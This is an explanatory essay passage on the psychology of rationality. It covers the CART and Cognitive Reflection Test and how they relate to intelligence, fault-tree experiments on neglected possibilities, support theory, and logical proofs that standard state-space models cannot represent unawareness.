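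Mindware also includes the habit of looking for evidence that could prove a claim false. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 8 and 5. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 5, but about 90% of people get it wrong, and about half choose A and 8. The 5 must be checked because a vowel on its other side would break the rule. Nothing on the other side of the 8 could break it, since the rule allows a consonant to have an even number too.

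People can also have harmful mindware, and Stanovich and West (2014) give astrology as an example in *What intelligence tests miss*. They divide rationality into a "fluid" part, made up of thinking dispositions, and a "crystallised" part, made up of knowledge that helps or hinders. The conservationist's problem might belong to either. The rule "before releasing an animal, ask what else it eats" counts as mindware, and she may not have learned it. If she knew the rule but did not bother to apply it, her problem was closer to miserliness.

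### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

In their book *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak presented the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART. It has 20 subtests, which fall into five groups:

| What the group covers | Subtests |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from evidence | Probabilistic and statistical reasoning; scientific reasoning |
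| Resisting an easy answer, tested directly | Reflection versus intuition; belief bias; ratio bias; disjunctive reasoning |
| Effects of miserly thinking, tested indirectly | Framing; anchoring; preference anomalies; argument evaluation; knowledge calibration; temporal discounting |
| Useful knowledge | Probabilistic numeracy; financial literacy; sensitivity to expected value; knowledge of risks |
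| Harmful mindware | Superstition; anti-science attitudes; conspiracy beliefs; dysfunctional personal beliefs |

The Jack and Anne problem tests disjunctive reasoning. Belief bias is the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. A person shows ratio bias if they would rather draw from a bowl with 9 winning tickets in 100 than from one with 1 in 10, because it has more winning tickets. The framing questions check whether people's choices change when only the wording of the options changes. The calibration questions check whether people who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time.

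The CART is a deliberately broad collection of subtests. *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, says the CART's designers preferred cheap subtests to the best available test of each skill. It also gives a correlation of 0.97 between the full CART and a short form. According to *Associations among the Subtests*, the short form uses 11 of the 20 subtests and takes most people less than two hours. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the full CART includes everything in the short form.

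The CART is less developed than a commercial IQ test. In an interview with Hale (2016), Stanovich says it demonstrates that a comprehensive test of rational thinking is possible, but that more steps remain before it becomes a standardised measure.

### How closely the scores agree

Before the CART, Stanovich and West had mostly compared intelligence with one reasoning task at a time. They found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks involving probability and scientific reasoning. The data came largely from university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population, and this tends to make correlations smaller. Stanovich and West say that even after correcting for this, a person's intelligence and rationality could still differ greatly.

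Ritchie (2017), in a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, points to a much larger correlation reported in the book itself. Scores on the full CART correlated at 0.695 with a composite of three cognitive ability tests (analogies, antonyms and word recognition). Ritchie thinks this undermines the claim that IQ tests ignore rationality, and that the book fails as a challenge to intelligence testing.

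Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, which here is 0.695² = 0.48, or 48%. Ritchie says that the two tests share "over two thirds" of their variance, but this must be a slip, since he gives the correct figure of nearly 50% in the same sentence. He expects that the overlap would be larger with a fuller IQ test and a correction for measurement error. That seems reasonable, and it means that we can't treat the other 52% as pure rationality, because some of it is noise.

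How can the correlation be 0.695 for the whole CART when it is only 0.20 to 0.35 for single tasks? Adding up many tasks can produce exactly this pattern. Each task depends a little on intelligence and a lot on other things, such as luck or familiarity with that sort of puzzle. When we total the scores, the other things partly cancel out and the small contributions from intelligence accumulate. For subtests with equal weight,

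correlation of the total with intelligence = k × r / √(k + k(k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of subtests, r is each subtest's correlation with intelligence, and ρ is the correlation between any two subtests. Suppose there are 20 subtests, with r = 0.30 and ρ = 0.15 (made-up values, though the first is in Stanovich and West's range). The result is 20 × 0.30 / √(20 + 380 × 0.15) = 6 / √77 = 0.68, very close to the figure for the real CART.

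So both sides can be right about the numbers. An intelligent person can easily fail any one rationality task, but across many such tasks intelligent people do considerably better than less intelligent people. Which fact matters more depends on whether we want to predict a single choice or how well someone reasons in general.

Burgoyne and colleagues studied the question with a different statistical method. They gave 331 people with a wide range of ability ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The rationality tests were Wason's card task, two tests of whether people neglect base rates, and one of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. They then estimated latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common and so leave out most of the random error in each.

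The latent correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54, so they share about 29% of their variance. This is lower than the CART's figure, even though removing measurement error normally raises a correlation. The choice of tests may explain the difference. The CART covers financial and statistical knowledge, and the composite that Ritchie discusses consists of verbal tests, which also depend heavily on what people have learned. Burgoyne's team used fewer rationality tests and concentrated on problem solving, memory and attention. They also found that a common ability explained performance on some of their rationality tests but not all of them, so rationality may be a less unified trait than intelligence. Stanovich and West expected this, and call rationality "multifarious".

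Attention control fully accounted for the link between rationality and working memory (the capacity to keep information in mind while using it), and partly accounted for the link with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a typical test of attention control, an asterisk flickers on a screen and the participant has to look away from it, despite a strong urge to look. Resisting the answer "10 cents" may be similar. But attention control is still an ability, and someone who has it may not be inclined to use it.

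The correlations are easier to compare if we ask how often dysrationalia would occur under each. If intelligence and rationality both follow the usual bell curve, how likely is someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, to be below average in rationality?

| Comparison | Correlation | Shared variance | Chance of below-average rationality at IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single task, within Stanovich and West's range | 0.30 | 9% | 26% |
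| Latent variables, Burgoyne and colleagues | 0.54 | 29% | 10% |
| The whole CART, Ritchie | 0.695 | 48% | 3% |

On the first figure, one very clever person in four reasons worse than average, and on the last, about one in forty does. Some of the people counted under the first figure were just unlucky on the day of the test. There is some dysrationalia on every figure, but "intelligence is no protection" is a fair summary of the first row and a poor one of the third. Clever people who reason worse than *other clever people* are much more common.

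### Is reflection just intelligence?

The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. The original test had three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. It is widely used to measure whether people stop and think, and scores predict, among other things, patience and scepticism about meaningless but profound-sounding statements. But because the questions involve arithmetic, critics suspected that the test measured only mathematical ability.

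*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) tested this through an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the CRT was only a maths test. Their co-authors were Andrew Meyer, Frederick and Daniel Kahneman.

They recruited 4,407 people online and gave them an eight-question CRT. In one question, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% gave the right price for the hammer, $15, and 67% said $30. Everyone then took eight maths questions of similar difficulty, taken from an entrance exam for graduate schools, which had no such tempting answers. The researchers used the two scores together to predict four other things:

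- numeracy, meaning plain arithmetic;
- beliefs, with higher scores for accepting evolution and for rejecting religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense;
- preferences about waiting for larger rewards and taking risks;
- reflection on trick questions that need little or no maths.

The numbers below are standardised regression coefficients. Each shows how much the outcome rises, in standard deviations, when one test score rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

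| Outcome | Maths test | CRT |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Preferences | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Reflection without maths | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The CRT predicted every outcome better than the maths test did, except arithmetic, which the maths test predicted better. The maths test had only eight questions, so it measured mathematical ability imperfectly, and the CRT might have been picking up ability that it missed. To check, the researchers estimated what an infinitely long maths test would have predicted, and found that the CRT still improved the prediction of every outcome.

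They also used a second-chance procedure to find out why the CRT predicts these things. After people had answered the questions on beliefs, preferences and reflection, the researchers showed them which CRT and maths questions they had got wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. This means many people could solve problems they had initially got wrong.

If the CRT predicts people's preferences because it measures mathematical ability, the second-chance score should predict them better, because it leaves out careless mistakes and so measures that ability more accurately. But if the CRT works because it measures the inclination to check one's answers, the second-chance score should predict preferences worse, because people who are told that an answer is wrong can correct it even if they would not have checked it themselves.

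When the researchers used both scores together, the first score had a larger coefficient than the second-chance score for preferences (0.28 against 0.02) and for reflection without maths (0.48 against 0.08). For numeracy, the second-chance score had the larger coefficient (0.55 against 0.11). For beliefs, the first and second-chance scores had almost the same coefficient (0.21 and 0.23), so this part of the evidence for a separate trait is weaker than the rest.

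The procedure is clever because it uses the same questions and the same people to separate ability from inclination. Still, the study doesn't show that people who reflect make better choices. The researchers scored preferences by counting how many of a person's choices matched those that people with high CRT scores had tended to make in earlier research, and they admit that this method has little theory behind it. Someone who takes a smaller payment today may need the money. Meyer and colleagues also acknowledge that their strongest claims rely heavily on statistical corrections for measurement error.

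A study by the psychologist Timothy Bates seems to contradict theirs. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that Bates analysed data on 1,570 people, including identical and fraternal twins. The participants had taken the CRT and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and finding patterns in sequences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins' scores are more similar, genes probably influence them.

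RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* describes three models that Bates compared. In the first, rationality is entirely separate from intelligence. In the second, the two overlap, but rationality is partly distinct. In the third, a single general factor alone explains the scores on all the tests. The third model fitted best, and Bates told Dolan that the CRT "is really a great little IQ test!" Both the CRT and the intelligence tests were strongly heritable.

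The CRT and intelligence need not be interchangeable, even if a single factor is enough to model the scores. Forum readers discussing the paper in *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability* report a correlation of 0.70 between the CRT and the general factor (the CRT's "loading"). If they read the diagram correctly, the factor accounts for about 49% of the variation in CRT scores. Much of the rest may be chance, because the test is short. Some may be specific to reflection, but not enough for a separate factor to improve the model.

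### How both studies can be right

Meyer and his colleagues held mathematical aptitude constant and found that the CRT still measures something more. Bates instead held constant what a broader set of tests has in common, and found little sign that the CRT measures anything beyond that. So whatever the CRT adds to a maths test could be part of general intelligence.

Another difference is that Bates looked at how test scores vary together, while Meyer's team looked at how well the scores predict beliefs and choices. A component that explains very little of how scores vary together can still improve those predictions. Even in Meyer's data, the CRT and the maths test have an estimated correlation of 0.88 after correcting for error. That leaves only about 23% of the variance unshared, but it seems to be the part that matters for predicting preferences.

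More recent data also show a large overlap. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), a German study of 249 people, found a correlation of 0.62 between a seven-question CRT and a short intelligence test. Correcting only for the unreliability of the CRT would raise this to about 0.74. People who scored higher on the CRT also made more choices that were correct according to probability theory, but this comparison alone does not show whether inclination or ability was responsible.

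The genetic results don't settle the matter either, because dispositions can be heritable too. *Heritability of preferred thinking styles and a genetic link to working memory*, another twin study, estimated that genes account for 34% of the differences in how much people *prefer* rational thinking, and that shared genes account for 60% of the relationship between this preference and working memory. An inclination and an ability can therefore run in the same families and still be different. The general factor may itself be partly a disposition, since people who like to check their answers will do better on IQ tests as well.

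No study has yet given people a full intelligence test and the CRT, used Meyer's second-chance procedure, and then tracked how their decisions turned out. If first-attempt CRT scores still predicted those outcomes after controlling for general intelligence, it would be hard to call reflection just another name for IQ.

### Life outside the laboratory

Ritchie's most damaging complaint is about what the CART predicts, not the size of the correlation. He argues that anyone who proposes a new test should show that it predicts something important that existing tests do not. The CART's creators say in their preface that they are not concerned with this, which Ritchie finds baffling given how much they emphasize what IQ tests miss.

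Some relevant evidence comes from a different test, which measures "decision-making competence." In a 2007 study described by Burgoyne and colleagues, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and two co-authors found that people with lower competence had more bad outcomes in life, even after controlling for fluid intelligence. The researchers counted bad outcomes with a questionnaire, the Decision Outcomes Inventory. Other studies that Burgoyne and colleagues cite link low competence to delinquency in adolescents and bankruptcy in adults.

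This is the right kind of evidence, and it favours Stanovich, but it isn't conclusive. Controlling for fluid intelligence leaves out vocabulary and general knowledge, which probably also help people stay out of trouble. Meyer's team also had to deal with the problem that when a test measures intelligence imperfectly, controlling for the score removes only part of intelligence's influence, and the rest may show up as an effect of competence. Bad outcomes can also affect how people think, since someone with serious debts may find it harder to concentrate on a test. The finding makes it likely that rationality tests capture something useful that tests of fluid intelligence miss, but it doesn't make it likely that teaching people to do better on rationality tests would prevent bankruptcies.

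### Puzzles with nothing missing

Someone who does well on these tests has shown that they can use the possibilities they are given. Wason's task shows all four cards, and the virus problem gives the base rate in its first sentence. Even people who get the Jack and Anne problem wrong know that Anne might be married or might not, which is why they choose "cannot be determined". They fail to work out what follows in each case. Bates describes irrationality, in this sense, as making "wrong decisions when we have all the information we need".

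The conservationist was not given all the information she needed. A perfect score on the CART would show that she takes base rates into account, checks her first answers and reasons through every case she lists, but not that she would have listed the native plants. In the second-chance procedure, people are told that an answer is wrong, which helps when they already have everything they need to correct it. But nobody tells a conservationist before the release that her table is missing a column.

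Some experiments on "myside bias", the tendency to judge things from one's own side, come a little closer. Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. When asked whether the United States should ban its sale, 78.4% said yes. They told another group that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was equally dangerous. When asked whether Germany should ban its sale, 51.4% said yes. Each group saw only one version, so participants would have had to think of the reverse case themselves to notice the bias. Stanovich and West report that, among university students, myside bias is almost unrelated to intelligence.

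But thinking of the reverse case only requires swapping two countries, and the researchers knew in advance which comparison was missing. The design also compares groups, so it cannot show which individuals would have thought of the reverse case. Fluid intelligence may well help people think of new possibilities, since Burgoyne and colleagues describe generating hypotheses as one way it supports rational thought. None of these tests measures how many relevant possibilities a person would think of unprompted, or whether they would expect to have missed some. Psychologists have studied that more directly by giving people lists of possible causes with some entries removed.

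## How people judge possibilities missing from a list

Engineers who need to know how a system might fail often draw a fault tree, a diagram whose branches are possible causes of the failure. They rely on these trees most for hazards like nuclear power, which are too new to have much of an accident record. If nobody thinks of a cause, the tree has no branch for it, so anyone who uses the tree has to allow for missing causes. In a 1978 paper, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed branches to test how well people do this.

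### A car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. They thought about trips delayed for at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each cause. One group saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a last branch called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

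Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". On a tree without the first three, "all other problems" covers all four, so it should have received 46.8%, but it received 14.0%.

If we delete the three missing branches (the starting system, the ignition and vandals) and scale up the rest until they add to 100%, "all other problems" gets 12.8%. Someone who forgot those causes completely would give this answer, and the students did only slightly better. The table gives the same comparison for the other short tree, and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

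| Who judged, and what was missing | "All other problems" on the full tree | Short tree, if they forgot the missing causes | Short tree, actual answer | Short tree, if they counted them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

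Slovic and his co-authors conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics went about a third of the way from forgetting the missing causes to counting them fully, while students with the same short tree went 4% of the way. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so some of this difference could be luck.

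The last column shows the figures that would match the answers of people who saw the full tree. Those people may be wrong about cars. With the full tree, mechanics blamed the battery for 41% of delays and students blamed it for 26%, so at least one group was wrong. The experiment tests consistency. Similar people gave very different answers to the same question because of what was on the page.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a short tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This finding is more worrying because, if the same thing happens with a table of risks, leaving out a danger makes the whole project look safer. The conservationist who forgets that moths can become pests may misjudge which problem she will have and also underestimate her chance of having one.

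### Why the missing causes get so little

The usual explanation is availability. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" may bring spark plugs to mind, but "all other problems" doesn't suggest anything in particular.

Two other explanations would make the students look more sensible. First, the categories may be ambiguous. A corroded battery terminal counts as a battery problem on the full tree, but someone whose tree has no battery branch might reasonably count it as a fault in the starting system rather than under "all other problems". Second, people may find the tree credible. They may assume that whoever drew it knew about cars and would have included the main causes, so little should be left over.

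Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed how people generated causes and sorted them into categories. Availability broadly threatened the accuracy of such estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever the tree's designers had not eliminated it. People had clear expectations about what a credible tree looks like, but these explained none of the underestimation, so it apparently did not come from an inference the students made about the experimenters.

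If availability is the main cause, an obvious remedy is to have people think of more possibilities before they judge. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo tried this with managers in 1988. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports an experiment in which people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed.

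This happened because they judged by how easily reasons came to mind. In further experiments in the same paper, people with little knowledge of the subject judged this way, whereas people with more knowledge relied on the reasons they recalled. So a long brainstorm may help an expert but mislead a novice.

The people who came up with more reasons allowed less for everything else. So getting better at conceiving possibilities will not automatically make someone better at allowing for the ones they haven't conceived, and may even make them worse at it.

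### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", a number for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of description A rather than description B is

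P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, which means spelling out some of the cases it covers, generally increases its support.

Suppose that for the conservationist, "the release goes to plan" has a support of 6 and "something goes wrong" has a support of 2 (both numbers are made up). She judges the probability of something going wrong to be 2 / (6 + 2) = 25%. A colleague rewords the second description as "the moths starve, or birds eat them, or they attack other plants, or something else goes wrong". This covers the same events, but its support might rise to 4. Her judged probability would then be 4 / (6 + 4) = 40%, even though she has learned nothing new about the moth.

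*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On the short list, "none of the above" got 50% on average. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" got 69% in total. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

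These doctors did much better than the students who judged car problems, because they gave the missing diagnoses most of the probability they should have received. Perhaps a doctor who reads about pain in that area thinks of appendicitis whether or not it is on the list.

Redelmeier and his co-authors attribute unpacking effects to both memory and attention. A longer list can remind people of something they overlooked, but it can also make them take more notice of something they already had in mind. Their next experiment shows that attention can be enough. Expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes:

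- dying in hospital (14% on average);
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%);
- living for between one and ten years (55%);
- living for more than ten years (69%).

Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. The physicians probably didn't forget that a patient might live for five years.

The formula shows how this can happen. If three outcomes would each have a support of 3 when spelled out, someone judging one of them may lump the other two together as "anything else" and give them a combined support of only 4 instead of 6. The outcome being judged then gets 3 / (3 + 4) = 43%. Judging each outcome this way gives a total of 129%. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, likewise start from the idea that alternatives lose support when people pack them together into a "residual".

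Support theory predicts that people's probability judgments will add up to about 100% when the alternative is just as specific as the outcome in question. Redelmeier's team asked some medical students how likely a patient was to survive his stay in hospital, and others how likely the same patient was to die during it. The answers averaged 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This counts against the idea that people simply overrate whatever an experimenter asks about, which would push the total above 100% even with only two outcomes.

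Unpacking can also change what people do. In a final experiment, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Some students may have taken the longer list as a hint. But both versions said many diagnoses were possible, and a doctor should have considered the serious ones either way.

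### When a longer list makes things worse

Unpacking does not always raise the estimate, so someone worried about a neglected danger cannot rely on listing more examples of it. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that unpacking had no effect when the examples were typical of the category, and lowered the estimate when they were atypical. "Death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" seems less likely than "death from disease", although the two mean the same thing. Presumably, the rare examples draw attention away from the common ones. Support theory in its original form cannot account for these lower estimates.

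In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that unpacking often makes an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. They propose that this happens because a longer description is harder to process, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

These results suggest that unpacking helps when it reminds people of something important they had overlooked, as when a colleague mentions native plants to the conservationist. A list of a dozen freak accidents might instead make her more confident in the release.

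### Listing what one doesn't know

A different remedy is to ask people what information they lack. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue that people are overconfident partly because they pay too little attention to missing evidence. In their first study, 134 students answered trivia questions and gave reasons for their confidence. Students whose reasons focused more on what they didn't know were less overconfident. But students who already felt unsure may have found it easier to think of gaps, so the result doesn't show that thinking about gaps lowers confidence.

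The second study was an experiment in which students answered eight questions with four possible answers each, such as which of four cars has the largest engine. Before stating their confidence, one group wrote down two missing pieces of information for each question ("I don't know what a CX-5 is"). Another group used an older technique called "consider the alternative" and wrote down two reasons one of the answers they had rejected might be right. A third group had no prompt.

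| Prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| List two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points. Only about half of this reduction came from lower confidence. The rest came from more correct answers, and that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

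The third study gives cleaner evidence. It had 250 participants and drew its questions at random from a large pool. Each person answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Considering the alternative cut overconfidence only from 4.5 to 3.4, although the difference between the two prompts' effects was not statistically significant.

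Walters and colleagues report that the prompt had most of its effect on topics where people were normally overconfident, reducing their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other topics, where people were already slightly underconfident, the change was only from −2.6 to −3.9. This selectivity matters because a prompt that made everyone less confident on every topic would do harm where people already judge well. The difference between the two effects just missed the usual threshold for significance, so the selectivity is promising but not established.

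Asking for only two unknowns may have been wise, given what happens when people struggle to think of more. The bigger limitation is that the right answer was always among the options on the screen, and participants lacked only facts about those options. The study therefore shows that thinking about gaps in their evidence can correct people's confidence, but not that it makes them allow for outcomes they haven't listed.

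### Who does better

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a short list, though they still didn't adjust for it completely. That fits the figures for the mechanics and the doctors.

We don't know whether intelligence helps. None of these experiments measured it, and nobody seems to have given the same people both an intelligence test and a fault tree with missing branches. A more intelligent person might well name more of the missing causes. There is less reason to expect that person to assign more probability to causes still unnamed, because someone who has just listed twelve may conclude that there are no more to find.

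The same gap exists for thinking dispositions. The nearest evidence comes from *Recognizing the Known Unknowns* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2023), in which 141 freelance software developers and computer science students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check a tempting first answer. They also estimated how likely they were, compared with an average developer, to introduce well-known security flaws into their code, and answered open questions about security. More reflective participants used more language expressing uncertainty if they were too optimistic about their own code, but less if they were realistic or pessimistic.

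This might mean that reflection moves people towards the right amount of doubt, but the study measured only how they talked, not whether they had overlooked any flaws. Walters's first study doesn't show a disposition either, because the same student was less confident on questions where he or she listed more unknowns. At least part of the effect therefore depends on the question rather than the person.

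A good test would give people a short fault tree on a subject they all know equally well. It would score separately how many missing causes they name and how much probability they assign to causes not on the tree. Researchers could then check whether intelligence and reflection predict each score.

### Forgetting and never having known

The students who saw no battery branch knew that car batteries can go flat, and most would surely have agreed at once that batteries belong on the list. Walters and colleagues call such a gap a "retrievable" unknown, because a prompt can bring the missing item to mind. Their example is an analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons, who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium but forgets to ask whether the country has any. The gap is "unretrievable" for someone who has never learned that enriched uranium matters, because no prompt can bring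 that fact to mind, though a teacher could supply it.

In the experiments on fault trees and on doctors, people neglected retrievable possibilities. This kind of neglect is also common outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues cite research from 1962 in which people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as a limit on how bad a flood could be, even though they could have imagined a higher one.

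Some of the engineering failures that Slovic and colleagues list are harder to classify. The DC-10 airliner's designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. They understood both pressure and controls but had not connected the two, much as the conservationist had not connected moths with pests. A prompt might have been enough for them to see the link, or they might have needed an accident.

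To remove a branch from a tree, the researchers must already know about it, and to score the answers they need a second group that can recognise it. Experiments of this design therefore cannot study a possibility that nobody has the concepts to describe. They could study people who lack a concept that the researchers have, for example by giving a tree of engine faults to someone who has never heard of an ignition system. Going further requires asking what an agent can represent, which is a question for logic.

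## Two proofs about the limits of what an agent can represent

Economists and logicians usually describe what a person knows using a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that these usual models cannot represent someone who is aware of some things and unaware of others. Their theorem applies to models of agents, whereas an older proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam applies to agents themselves and limits what any computer program could learn to predict.

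### Knowledge as a set of states

Write Ω for the set of all states. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains, and ¬E is the set of states in which event E does not happen. Two operators turn one event into another:

- K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened.
- U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E.

The operators can be stacked. K(¬K(E)), for example, is the set of states in which the agent knows that she does not know E.

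Dekel and his co-authors illustrate this with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. If a human intruder came in the night (state a), the dog would have barked. If a strange dog came (state b), the cat would have howled. If nobody came (state c), there would have been silence. Watson understands what a bark or a howl means, but he draws no conclusion from silence, so in state c he still considers all three states possible.

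State a is the only state in which Watson knows that there was a human intruder, so K({a}) = {a} and ¬K({a}) = {b, c}. State b is the only state in which he can rule out a human intruder, so K({b, c}) = {b}. So in state c he doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Several economists had suggested that this double ignorance could represent unawareness.

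Suppose we define Watson as unaware of an event when he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on. This definition doesn't work. It makes him unaware of the human intruder only in state c, so {c} is the event that he is unaware of the intruder. But it also makes him aware of {c} in every state. In state c, he is therefore unaware of the intruder yet aware of being unaware of the intruder, which makes no sense.

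### The theorem

The theorem shows that the problem is not limited to Watson. It uses three conditions on unawareness, which another of the paper's examples helps explain. Someone is having a house built, and it has not occurred to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants.

**Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If he is unaware of an event, he does not know it, and he does not know that he does not know it. (If somebody asked him about the regulations, he would realise at once that he didn't know, but the question would also have made him aware of them.)

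**KU introspection** means that K(U(E)) = ∅, so the agent never knows that he is unaware of a specific event E. He may well know that he has overlooked *something*, but he can't know that he has overlooked the driveway regulations.

**AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If he is unaware of an event, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The theorem also assumes necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows that one of the states in Ω is the true one. This seems harmless because Ω includes every possibility.

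Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives a short version of the proof:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E).
3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), because K(U(E)) is empty and so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

So U(E) is empty for every event E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

Suppose the homeowner is unaware of the regulations. He must then be unaware of his unawareness, so he can't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of them. But "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state, which makes it the same event as Ω. He always knows Ω, so he does know it, which is a contradiction.

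Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. Suppose only that anyone who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it (monotonicity). Dekel and colleagues show that an agent who is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing. Alternatively, suppose anyone who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Then an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything, and again knows nothing.

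Real people do overlook driveway regulations while knowing plenty of other things, so the theorem is a reason to change the model. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two of the model's assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that whether someone knows a statement, or is aware of it, depends only on the set of states in which it is true. Together, these assumptions require the same set of states to serve as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's, even though the agent's description should leave out whatever the agent has not thought of.

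### An objection, and a simpler theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but reject the claim in the 1998 paper's title. Some states in a model describe situations that the analyst cares about, while others only represent what the agent considers possible. The proof requires the three conditions to hold in all of these states. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the agent is unaware of something, ordinary logic holds in every state, and the three conditions hold in the state that represents reality. In one of the other states, however, the agent knows that she is unaware of a specific event. This seems acceptable, since Dekel and colleagues themselves suggest allowing states in which ordinary logic fails.

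But Fritz and Lederman also prove a result that has to hold only in the real state. It uses two principles that most theorists of awareness accept. Anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q.

The conservationist from the earlier example is aware that the moth might eat the cactus but has never thought of the moth as a pest. "The moth eats the cactus" is true in the same states as "the moth eats the cactus, and it either becomes a pest or doesn't", so a standard model treats them as one event. She must therefore be aware of the second part, "it either becomes a pest or doesn't". By the principle about negation, she is aware of its opposite, "it becomes a pest and it doesn't". By the principle about parts, she is then aware that it might become a pest. The same steps work for any other event, so anyone who is aware of one thing is aware of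 everything.

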